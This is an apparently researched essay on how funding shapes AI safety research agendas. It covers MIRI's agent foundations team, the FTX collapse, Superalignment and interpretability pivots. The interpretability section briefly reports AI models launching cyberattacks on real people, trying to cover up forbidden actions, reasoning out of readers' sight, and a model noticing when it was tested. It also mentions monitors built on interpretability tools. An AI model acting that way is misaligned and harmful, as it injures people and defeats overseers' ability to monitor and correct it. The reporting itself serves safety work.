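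He also thought secrecy slowed research, because outsiders can't point out mistakes or suggest improvements. Some people at MIRI disagreed. His argument may apply better to his own work than to the 2017 programme, since a theorem about trust is less likely than a new training method to help someone build a dangerous machine.

Once he was independent, he could act on this. In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski (2026) describes taking on four students in spring 2025 and opening their weekly meetings to others. In November he joined a writing retreat and published a post every day. He also recorded most of the meetings, but had uploaded only two of the recordings by January 2026 because he disliked listening to himself.

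By then Demski had funding for both 2025 and 2026 and had published a second paper on trust. In his earlier one, an agent modified itself only through special actions whose effects it knew for certain. The new paper allows any action to carry some risk of disrupting the agent's thinking. For example, a robot that climbs a ladder might fall and damage its processor without intending to modify itself. Demski called the change an incremental improvement.

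His research focus also shifted a little. He had spent years looking for a decision procedure that an agent could trust in the widest possible range of situations. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, says in its profile *Abram Demski* that he now puts less emphasis on this and wants to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. He imagines two logical inductors, which are reasoners whose probabilities behave like market prices. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. He asks when the human one should trust the AI one.

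This sounds more relevant to a funder than perfecting decision theory, so money could have influenced him somewhat. But he made the change after he had found a donor, and he stayed within the same line of research and still used mathematics developed at MIRI.

### Eisenstat's grants and his theory of concepts

Eisenstat had an easier time with grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rejected Demski in 2024, but its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $103,000 for Eisenstat's research, all of it recommended by one panel of three people. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $593,000 for him.

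SFF tries to fund projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others aren't. This suits a small and disputed field, which can survive with one or two enthusiasts on a panel. Agent foundations had similarly depended on Soares and Yudkowsky.

In 2025, Soares and Bourgon sat on the six-person panel that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's money, though SFF didn't publish their individual recommendations. MIRI was also due to receive half of his grant on his behalf, and a nonprofit called Ashgro was to receive the rest. MIRI had decided against sponsoring the team as a group, but it evidently separated less completely from Eisenstat, so his career is weaker evidence of what researchers do when their employer abandons them.

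The main new result from the former team is "condensation", Eisenstat's theory of why some ways of dividing the world into concepts are better than others. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled as relevant to any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little as possible.

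Suppose the desk answers questions about fluids and about animal populations. Each subject needs 50 pages of its own, and both need the same 100 pages on differential equations. There are at least three ways to arrange the material:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 200 | 200 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 150 | 300 |
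| Three notebooks, with the equations kept separately | 150 | 200 |

The three notebooks are never worse than the alternatives, and they separate out differential equations, a useful concept that both subjects share. Ordinary data compression wouldn't necessarily do this, because its only goal is to make the whole collection short. The result can be a jumble that someone has to unpack completely before looking anything up.

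The mathematical version replaces pages with entropy, which measures how much information something is expected to contain. The clerk must always fetch at least as much information as the answers contain, and Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if the clerk never has to fetch more than that. He proved that any two arrangements close enough to perfect contain approximately the same concepts, so people who organised the same information separately could translate between their notebooks.

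If the theorem applied to an advanced AI, people might find their own concepts inside it, even if nobody had taught it to think as they do. Demski hopes the theorem will help define ideas such as agency and alignment in a way that still makes sense after an AI changes how it understands the world. But the theory concerns the best case, in which information can be organised very neatly. The theorem doesn't show that a real AI organises its knowledge this way, or that an AI people can understand will share their goals.

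### A new home that raised little

While Demski and Eisenstat were looking for grants, supporters were trying to find the researchers a new organisation. In June 2024 the person who had written the unpublished open letter expected that an umbrella organisation would suit most of them.

AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, came closest to filling that role. Mateusz Bagiński created it, and MATS later listed Demski as an AFFINE research scientist. AFFINE doesn't appear in SFF's published table for 2024. In 2025 SFF recommended two grants to it, of $165,000 and $79,000. The total of $244,000 was far too little to employ the old team. It would have paid Demski for about 20 months at the rate he requested, or one person for a little over a year at MIRI's average cost.

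AFFINE later focused on training. According to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, it held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for 30 people, with Demski among the mentors. Its organisers wanted to run a second one and eventually build a hub that would support several research organisations. Meanwhile, they were asking for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months.

### Agent foundations in 2026

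The researchers' prospects improved when they joined Resolution, which includes people from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, another AI safety research group. Before anyone trains superintelligent AI, Resolution wants stronger reasons to expect that it will be safe. It is looking for them by combining theory with experiments and investing heavily in using AI to automate the research.

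Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduces a group made up of Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen was previously in the small group that Soares mentored at MIRI. The team plans to build on condensation and on Demski's work on trust, look for better foundations for game theory, and hire more researchers.

Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution in July 2026, Coefficient's largest grant for technical AI safety. Coefficient was formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose advisers had doubted the value of agent foundations ten years earlier. The grant is for Resolution as a whole, so it doesn't show that Coefficient has changed its mind about agent foundations. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay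 well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer.

Gillen's reasons for joining are close to MIRI's reasons for leaving the field. He thinks agent foundations, like most AI safety research, probably won't be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally considers delaying or stopping the race to build it a higher priority. But he sees value in "continuing to chip away" at what people will need to know. Someone can agree with MIRI about what the world needs most and still think that a mathematician with years of experience in agent foundations should keep working on it.

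He also worried that Resolution's work on automation might help make AI more capable and so leave less time. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this by using existing AI. He hopes AI will speed up the team's own research, but doesn't know by how much.

**Funding outside Resolution.** SFF is the other important funder. In 2025 it recommended money for several people and groups whose work is close to agent foundations:

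| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat's research | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| AFFINE | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL, a laboratory that develops Vanessa Kosoy's approach | $140,000 |

These add up to about $1.7 million, or 5% of everything SFF recommended that year. That is probably more than MIRI saved each year by closing the team, but it was spread over more people across the wider field. The money came from one person, the investor Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF's grants.

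Alignment research in general also has more money. The UK AISI has a £27 million programme that received more than 800 applications and made 60 awards in its first round. Researchers in agent foundations can apply to programmes like this, but they compete with everyone else in alignment.

Agent foundations is still a small field. Resolution's team has five members, and Wentworth, Lorell and Payor have their own funding. In 2024 the nonprofit ALTER reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy, and that Gergely Szucs was working on the same theory. Newcomers have joined a group called Dovetail. According to its *Contributors* page, they include Alfred Harwood, a physicist who became interested in the subject in early 2024. Allowing for people who are harder to find, perhaps 15 to 40 people spend much of their time on agent foundations,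 though this is a guess and depends on how much neighbouring theory one includes.

### Why did they stay?

Conviction is a good explanation for why Demski continued the same research, since he expected to earn much more elsewhere. People inside and outside MIRI had also encouraged him to continue, which probably made it easier to turn down better pay.

His skills may have mattered too. He had worked on agent foundations in some form for more than a decade, and much of what he knew would have been less useful in other kinds of AI research. A researcher in that position might stay even after losing some confidence in the subject, because starting again would be difficult. Garrabrant hasn't given a comparable public account of his choices, so it is hard to tell how much this applied to him.

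The shock was also milder than it might have been, because Demski found a donor within about six months and Eisenstat had a grant in the same year. Neither went several years without support, so what they would have done then is unknown. If Demski had found neither a donor nor a grant, he might have taken the $100 an hour.

People who stay in a field are easier to find than people who leave, because they keep publishing on the same subjects and their names appear in grant tables and announcements. If the team had six members and everyone except Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant changed subject, only half stayed. How many stayed also depends on how narrowly one defines the subject. All three still work on agent foundations, but at the end of 2024 Demski knew of nobody else who had once studied how an agent can trust its successor and was still doing so.

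Losing MIRI's money more clearly affected how much research they could do, and with whom. Demski lost months to applications, job hunting and the legal details of a donation. Supporters wanted to keep the group together in 2024, but AFFINE never had enough money to employ the researchers. The three became one team again only after Resolution offered them jobs.

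## How have other AI safety groups changed course, with and without pressure from money?

Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant kept working on agent foundations after MIRI stopped paying them, but they had unusual skills and found new donors fairly soon. Many more researchers faced a similar loss of funding in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and AI safety lost one of its largest funders. Other groups lost support because a donor's interests narrowed or because their own company preferred to spend on something else. A few, like MIRI, changed direction without expecting to run short of money.

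Comparing these cases with MIRI's requires knowing what happened to each group's funding and research, which changed first, and what reasons people gave. It also requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, which is always partly guesswork.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX's owners paid for the Future Fund, which made grants for work on AI risk, pandemics and other long-term threats to humanity. Its team resigned on 10 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) explained in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many it had already promised. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the fund's commitments at about $160 million. The fund's collapse was unrelated to the quality of anyone's AI research, so for the people who lost grants it was almost purely a funding shock.

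The shock also affected groups that FTX had never funded. Open Philanthropy now had many more applicants, and its capital had shrunk over the year, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's owner, had fallen. It paused most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community, apart from some urgent grants. It had ended the pause by early 2023, but it then held grants to a higher standard.

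To set the standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months in these areas, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. They ranked the grants by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They then sorted the list into tiers and looked for a cut-off that would give a sustainable rate of spending. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted would clearly have met the new standard. Including a tier that it would fund only under certain conditions raised the figure to 70%, and its best single guess was 55%.

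Open Philanthropy still expected its total giving in these areas to stay level or rise. But more projects were competing for the money, so many could lose their funding even if total giving did not fall.

The new standard didn't favour any subject by name. But the ranking relied on rough estimates and grantmakers' intuitions, so subjects they doubted would have lost more than subjects they liked. Some readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the ranking. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether theoretical research did worse than experiments.

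Open Philanthropy could have kept its old standard for longer by spending faster. It estimated how much it could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund of $100 million can pay out about $13 million a year for ten years, $8 million for 20, or $5.5 million for 50. One reader thought Open Philanthropy's range was too cautious for people who expected AGI soon. People who expect the next decade to be the most important have little reason to save for 2070, so the size of this shock depended partly on the funder's own timelines.

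The record is better for two of FTX's larger grantees. Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX* describes a page on which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, disclosed its FTX money. The wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* says ARC voluntarily returned $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It also says FTX paid the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and that the bankruptcy estate later investigated the payment. Longterm Wiki checked these claims and found that its cited source doesn't support them, so the details are uncertain.

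Open Philanthropy's grants make the account of ARC more plausible. In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, it gave ARC exactly $1.25 million for general support and CAIS $5.16 million. The match with FTX's grant to ARC could be a coincidence, and Open Philanthropy may already have been considering both grants. But if it was replacing FTX's money, ARC lost nothing and CAIS lost at most about a fifth of what FTX had paid it. That suggests a group with a strong reputation could replace a rich funder within weeks. Neither ARC nor CAIS is known to have dropped a line of research because of the collapse.

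Other grantees had a harder time. Longterm Wiki's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* summarises an April 2023 article that describes sudden losses, cancelled projects and organisations unsure of their future. Open Philanthropy had invited affected grantees to apply for help, but *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* said they would have to meet the funder's usual standard, which it expected to raise. Some of the cancelled projects would presumably have gone ahead if FTX had survived.

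It is much less clear what the people on those projects did next. Even a complete list of their careers would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the Future Fund's team resigned. Someone who moved from theory to language models in 2023 may have needed a grant, or ChatGPT may have convinced them that language models mattered.

### Money for a particular question

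A funder can also influence research directly by announcing what it will pay for, as the Future Fund was doing when it collapsed. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed or tested the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. The fund wanted critics to examine these assumptions because its giving depended on them. The competition was due to stay open until 23 December.

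One researcher had spent a couple of weeks on arguments about AI risk and planned to spend five more writing a prize entry. After the collapse, the researcher publicly asked whether another funder would take over the prizes. This is a small but unusually clear example of money influencing a choice of topic. The researcher may have found the question important anyway, but was planning to spend the next five weeks on it partly because of the prize.

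Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, with two first prizes of $50,000 each, a thirtieth of the most the Future Fund had offered. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets weren't expecting advanced AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that evolution provides no evidence for the "sharp left turn", an idea of Soares's that his small research group at MIRI had started from. People therefore kept working on the question after most of the prize money was gone, though it is hard to know how many of the essays they would have written with no prize.

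Open Philanthropy had already put far more money into alignment research on deep learning systems. In April 2022 it awarded $14.5 million to such projects, about a fifth of its grants on AI risk that year. A theorist who wanted a share of this money had to find a connection to deep learning. The grants fitted doubts about agent foundations that Open Philanthropy already held. In February 2025 it announced a larger successor, with about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Most of these involved experiments on language models, but a few left room for theory.

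Some calls of this sort favour mathematical work over experiments. ALTER offered $50,000, and possibly a job, for the best contribution to Kosoy's mathematical approach to alignment by October 2023. One eligible topic was the mathematical properties of a definition of intelligence. The prize was much smaller than Open Philanthropy's call, but agent foundations is such a small field that even one extra researcher would have been noticeable.

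UK AISI's call for alignment projects drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 applications reached a second stage. The successful projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the funding. Many of the applicants probably wouldn't have proposed an alignment project in that form without the call. But researchers can also describe their existing work in terms that suit a funder, and the list of successful projects doesn't show which ones did.

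### A donor's limited attention

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's grant money. In 2024 it decided to stop funding a few smaller subjects, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and to avoid new causes for the time being. It wasn't short of money, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in the areas it already supported.

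Good Ventures said it wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had the time and energy for. Moskovitz added that every grant placed demands on him beyond the money, because people expected him to understand and defend what he funded. He gave the example of insect welfare. He thought someone might persuade him that it deserved money that could otherwise help chickens, cows or pigs, but no one had yet, and he preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it. One critic thought "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't consider the work valuable. Both explanations could be true, since people tend to find time for things they consider valuable.

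Here the donor was choosing topics, and some grantees lost funding for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work. Good Ventures ruled out, among other subjects, the question of whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring as a new area. A decision like this may have its largest effect on projects that never begin, which a count of cancelled grants would miss.

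In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again, and to consider a few other subjects case by case. This suggests that research on a subject can recover when a donor's views change, though it may not recover completely, because researchers who took other jobs in the meantime may not return.

The clearest loss is Lightspeed Grants, which Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting before Good Ventures announced its changes. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had built the programme to help more donors give to causes like AI safety. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, wanted Open Philanthropy to pay for developing and running it. Open Philanthropy declined, and cut its funding for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. Habryka wrote in 2024 that he was still excited about Lightspeed Grants but had stopped working on it, largely because of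 the cut.

Habryka admitted that it wasn't crazy for Open Philanthropy to think Jaan Tallinn was better placed to pay for the programme. He also said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from working on it over the years, so the loss of money wasn't the only influence. Still, the programme's leader wanted to continue, and most of the work stopped after a funder withdrew. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, had the money for agent foundations but had lost their enthusiasm for it.

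### Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Computing power matters to research on large neural networks much as money does, because researchers can't run their experiments without it.

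Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in its last months. He also wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI*. The departures continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that the company had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He didn't think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described them as "just people sort of individually giving up".

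An OpenAI spokesperson, by contrast, said the company was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams, where OpenAI let them work on similar projects. Leike went to lead similar research at Anthropic. Closing the team split up the researchers and probably slowed their work, but didn't end it.

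It is hard to say how much the computing power mattered. With the full amount, the team would probably have run more experiments and might have lasted longer. But some of its members also distrusted the company's direction, which more computing power wouldn't have fixed. Kokotajlo had begun to worry before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and the company quickly reinstated him. Three directors who cared particularly about the safety of AGI then lost their seats, which in his view "sealed the deal".

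Superalignment is also hard to classify as a change made under pressure or one made freely. OpenAI had plenty of computing power, but its leaders gave the team less than they had promised because they had other uses for it. A member of MIRI's agent foundations team could have described June 2024 similarly, as the loss of support from an organisation that could afford to continue. The main difference is that MIRI's leaders said openly that they no longer expected enough from the research, whereas OpenAI kept saying that this kind of safety research was important.

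### A gift too large for its original plan

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had the opposite problem to FTX's grantees. In 2021 the developers of Shiba Inu, a dog-themed cryptocurrency, sent Vitalik Buterin a huge quantity of it, hoping his name would attract buyers. The dog-themed coins in his wallet were at one point worth more than $1 billion on paper. He thought the price was a bubble, so he sold some quickly. He gave about half of the remaining Shiba Inu to an Indian COVID-19 relief fund and the rest to FLI.

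Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its coins because there were few buyers for so many, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026). FLI raised about $500 million, at least 20 times what he expected.

Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes Buterin's description of the plan FLI had shown him, a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing all the major existential risks, including biological and nuclear ones, and for promoting peace and helping people find out the truth. Buterin says FLI later made cultural and political action on AI its priority because it believed AGI was arriving fast. This is a disappointed donor's account of FLI's reasons, so it may be incomplete.

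FLI had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years before the gift, and in March 2023 it published the open letter proposing the six-month pause that Yudkowsky thought too short. The change was therefore in emphasis, from a broad set of risks towards AI and from research and general initiatives towards campaigning.

In this case the money came first, but without any pressure to campaign. Buterin would have preferred the original plan. He worries that large, well-funded political campaigns have unintended results, and that governments that restrict dangerous technology often exempt their own security agencies, which he considers a major source of the risk. According to MEXC's *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026), he recently put about $40 million into open-source technology meant to make the world safer, including secure hardware and systems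 for detecting pandemics. He still praises some of FLI's recent work, including a declaration in support of AI that serves people.

If FLI had received $20 million instead, its leaders would probably have come to the same view of AGI and campaigned on a smaller scale. The gift let FLI afford the new priority and made it less dependent on its donors' approval. If FLI had needed to ask Buterin for money every year, it would have had a stronger reason to follow the plan he had liked.

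### Interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into parts people can understand and describing how those parts work together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to building a highly precise MRI scanner for AI. He thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track, and that it might succeed before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

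In December 2026, the interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team also began studying how models think above the level of their smallest parts.

Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic's Claude models and other AI systems had seriously misbehaved, including by launching cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers were well placed to find out. This need was growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who only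 read what it writes may miss more of what it is doing.

The old goal had also proved difficult. The team was still far from a full account of a model's mechanisms, but it was making good progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Like MIRI when it turned to policy, the team had a disappointing long-term project and a more promising short-term one.

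Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an approach that moves away from ambitious reverse-engineering, focuses on problems directly in the way of a good outcome from AGI, and uses experiments to measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrated the point with work at Anthropic on a Claude model that could tell when people were testing it. Researchers got better results by simply adjusting the model's internal activity than with more complicated methods, and such results make it harder to justify spending years perfecting complicated tools.

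Neither team cited a shortage of money, and both belong to companies that spend enormous sums on AI. Financial interests could still have influenced them, because a company that sells an AI model has more commercial interest in monitors that work this year than in a complete theory of neural networks. The teams' public explanations can't show how much this mattered, since a safety researcher and a product manager could both want the same monitor.

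Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the prospects for understanding neural networks were far better than most of the field believed. Many researchers think networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, so nobody can read the neurons without first untangling those ideas. Cammarata thinks the field misread the early evidence. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, researchers could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons by their most generous measure. In a preliminary study of a newer open model, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

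The exact percentage depends on what counts as one job, and understanding single neurons is much less than understanding a whole model. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, which benefits if the field looks promising. But the essay shows that researchers who had seen the same field develop could reach opposite conclusions about its long-term goal. If Cammarata is right, Anthropic's team may have moved away from that goal just as it was becoming easier to reach.

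### Does money choose the topic or the survivors?

The table compares the cases in which a particular group or project gained or lost support.

| Case | Money or computing power | Research or activity | Which changed first | Likely course otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC and CAIS | FTX funding ended, Open Philanthropy gave similar sums | No known change of subject | Money | Much the same |
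| Less fortunate FTX grantees | Lost promised grants | Some cancelled projects | Money | More projects finished |
| Lightspeed Grants | Open Philanthropy withdrew support | Mostly stopped | Money | Continued |
| Superalignment | Less computing power than promised | Team closed, similar work continued elsewhere | Computing power, along with trust in the company | Lasted longer, perhaps not by much |
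| FLI | About $500 million from one gift | More campaigning on AI | Money, then beliefs about AGI | A smaller campaign |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | No known shortage | Work with quicker benefits | Evidence about models and methods | More of the original research if it had gone better |

When a group lost support, its leaders usually still believed in the work. They looked for another funder, moved to another employer or stopped reluctantly. When there was no evident pressure, people changed course after coming to believe that something else was more useful. One way to tell the two apart is to see what happens when support returns. Leike resumed similar research once he had a new employer, and Habryka was still enthusiastic about a programme he couldn't afford to run. When MIRI received large gifts in 2026, it expanded its communications and governance work but didn't bring back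 its agent foundations team.

By this test, money mostly affected which people and projects survived. But a funder can change what a whole field studies without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose ten theory groups and ten experimental groups need money, and the only funder can afford ten. If it chooses the experimental groups, the theorists find other jobs, and experiments go from half the field to all of it.

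Open Philanthropy's 2022 call could have worked this way even if no theorist applied. New researchers would also have noticed where the jobs were. Someone starting a doctorate hasn't spent a decade working on self-trust and can easily choose a better-funded subject. The UK's programme and the AI Worldview Prize both attracted people whose plans were still open. Money therefore probably influences newcomers' topics more than established researchers' topics, though nobody seems to have followed enough of either group to measure the difference.

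Donors' preferences for topics also depend on their beliefs. Good Ventures had plenty of money when it withdrew from some subjects, and its leaders acted on their own view of what was worth their attention. Much like MIRI, it changed its agenda without financial pressure, though the change caused a financial problem for its grantees. Some of the apparent influence of money on AI safety therefore comes from the opinions of a few people who decide which researchers get grants.

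### Do shorter timelines explain the unforced changes?

Shorter timelines favour research with quick results, as the earlier calculation for agent foundations suggests. On the same assumptions, if the median estimate for AGI fell from nine years to three, the chance of finishing before AGI would fall from 89% to 71% for an 18-month project and from 46% to 10% for a ten-year project. Someone whose forecast changed in this way would have good reason to prefer the sort of work that Anthropic's interpretability team now does.

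Timelines seem to explain FLI's change best, at least on Buterin's account, and they explain part of MIRI's. They explain the interpretability teams' changes less well, because most of the reasons those teams gave would hold even if AGI were decades away. Companies would still need to find out why a model had attacked someone's computer, and a method that performed badly on today's models would still be disappointing.

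Urgency also led Amodei to the opposite conclusion. He wanted more effort put into ambitious interpretability so that people would understand AI before it became too powerful. People who expect AGI at the same time can disagree about whether a project is too slow to finish before then. Amodei thought a precise scanner for AI might be within reach, and Cammarata is now optimistic too.

People who agree that a project is too slow can replace it with different things. MIRI and FLI turned to politics, while the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind turned to more practical research. Resolution is hiring theorists and hopes that AI will speed up their work. Buterin, who shares much of FLI's concern about AI, is funding secure hardware and pandemic detection. Short timelines can explain why they all want results soon, but their choices also depend on what they are good at and whom they trust to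 act.

A better test would compare the same people's forecasts before and after they changed course. MIRI's 2023 survey of its researchers recorded such forecasts after the institute had already made research a lower priority. Anthropic and Google DeepMind explained what their teams had learned about models and methods, but gave little indication of whether the researchers' expected date for AGI had changed.

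## How much can one change without money pressure prove?

MIRI's withdrawal from agent foundations refutes the claim that research groups change course only when they run short of money. It is much weaker evidence about why groups usually change course, because it is a single case and nobody can observe what MIRI would have done with less money or different leaders. The comparisons with other groups also depended on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. A natural experiment replaces some of those guesses with data.

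### How a natural experiment works

Suppose a donor goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to research, and 50 AI safety researchers lose their grants. The theoretical share of their papers falls from 60% before the bankruptcy to 30% two years later. Losing the money could explain the drop, but so could an impressive new language model that came out in the same month and drew people away from theory.

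Now take another 50 researchers, whose donors stayed in business. Their share of theoretical papers fell from 30% to 20% over the same two years. They saw the same language model but kept their grants, so their fall of 10 percentage points is an estimate of what would have happened to everyone without the bankruptcy. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Write L for the share among those who lost their grants, K for the share among those who kept them, and 0 and 1 for before and after:

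effect = (L₁ − L₀) − (K₁ − K₀) = (30 − 60) − (20 − 30) = −20 percentage points

The collapse of FTX might suit this method, because the Future Fund had paid some grants and only promised others. ChatGPT appeared soon afterwards, but comparing the two groups of grantees would remove its effect if it influenced both about equally.

*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (Renson and Westreich, 2025) formally sets out the three assumptions this method needs. The first is that the papers people wrote after losing or keeping their grants are the ones that losing or keeping a grant would produce. The second is that nobody changed subject early because they saw the bankruptcy coming. The third, called parallel trends, is that without the bankruptcy the share of theoretical papers would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

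The parallel trends assumption is the hardest to defend. In the example, theory fell from 30% to 20% of the work of researchers who kept their grants, so the method assumes that the others would also have dropped 10 points, from 60% to 50%. But a fall from 30% to 20% is also a fall of one third. If the others would have cut their theory by a third too, they would have ended at 40%, and losing the grants lowered their share by only 10 points instead of 20. Renson and Westreich point out that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale to the other.

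They also object to calling every such comparison a natural experiment. People trust a study of lottery winners because the draw had nothing to do with how healthy the winners would otherwise have been. Subtracting one group's change from the other's doesn't provide a similar reason for trust. Researchers often check that the two groups were moving in parallel before the event, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns that groups can move in parallel for years and then diverge for a reason unrelated to the event.

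*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) applies the method to economists' research topics. In early 2025, US government agencies began screening research grants, and the press published a list of words they were flagging, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The study uses 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 to compare American universities that relied heavily on federal research money with those that relied on it less. Before 2025, the two groups used the flagged words about equally often when writing about gender, race or the environment. Afterwards, the share of papers using the words in this way fell by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others.

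This result is not very robust. The 2.5-point estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the 2.7-point estimate meets it. When Rohner and colleagues followed individual authors and classified them by their own university rather than their team's, the fall was only 1.2 points and not significant. But some economists seem to have changed their subject and not just their vocabulary, because about half the decline came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment.

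Few of these economists had federal money to lose, as only 6.5% of the American papers acknowledged a National Science Foundation grant. The decline also appeared in papers without federal funding. Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship is a better explanation than cancelled grants. People can therefore respond to a threat to their own funding, or their university's, before losing it. Large reserves don't completely protect an organisation from this, so MIRI's worry about falling below its reserve target counts a little against treating its decision as free of pressure.

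### Why MIRI's case is different

MIRI didn't suddenly lose money in 2024, as some researchers do in the invented example, so it would belong with the researchers who kept their grants. The study includes those researchers to show how much people change when nothing happens to their funding. One organisation can't show that, just as one researcher who gave up theory couldn't have shown the average fall of 10 points.

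MIRI's leaders closed the team because they expected too little from its research, which makes it hard to tell how the closure affected agent foundations. If the field then did badly, the closure might have harmed it, or the leaders might have been right about its prospects. A donor's bankruptcy is easier to learn from, because it ends funding for promising and unpromising research alike.

MIRI also lacks a good comparison case. A proper one would be an institute with similar researchers, reserves and beliefs about AI, whose leaders did not see a promising alternative in 2023. MIRI's own history is a partial substitute, since its income more than tripled in 2021 and its spending then fell. But both AI and public interest in it were very different in 2024.

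The case is still useful as a counterexample. One vaccinated child who catches measles refutes the claim that the vaccine always works, but measuring how well it works requires comparing infection rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Similarly, MIRI's withdrawal refutes the claim that only financial pressure changes research agendas, but few people believe that. More people believe that agendas mainly follow money. That claim allows for exceptions, so one exception can make it less likely but can't refute it.

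### How much less likely?

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much one change proves. A person starts with the odds of one belief against another, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the first belief is true than if the second is.

Suppose someone thinks research agendas are equally likely to follow mainly judgement or mainly money, so the odds are 1 to 1. They then learn that a well-funded institute dropped its best-known research. If this is three times as likely when agendas mainly follow judgement as when they mainly follow money, the odds become 3 to 1, and the probability they give to judgement being the main influence rises from 50% to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

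The ratio of 3 is invented and depends on MIRI's money having been secure. If MIRI's shrinking reserves count as financial pressure, the closure is less surprising under the hypothesis that agendas follow money, because an organisation spending its savings has a reason to cut something. A ratio of only 1.5, for example, would make the odds 1.5 to 1 and raise belief in judgement to just 60%.

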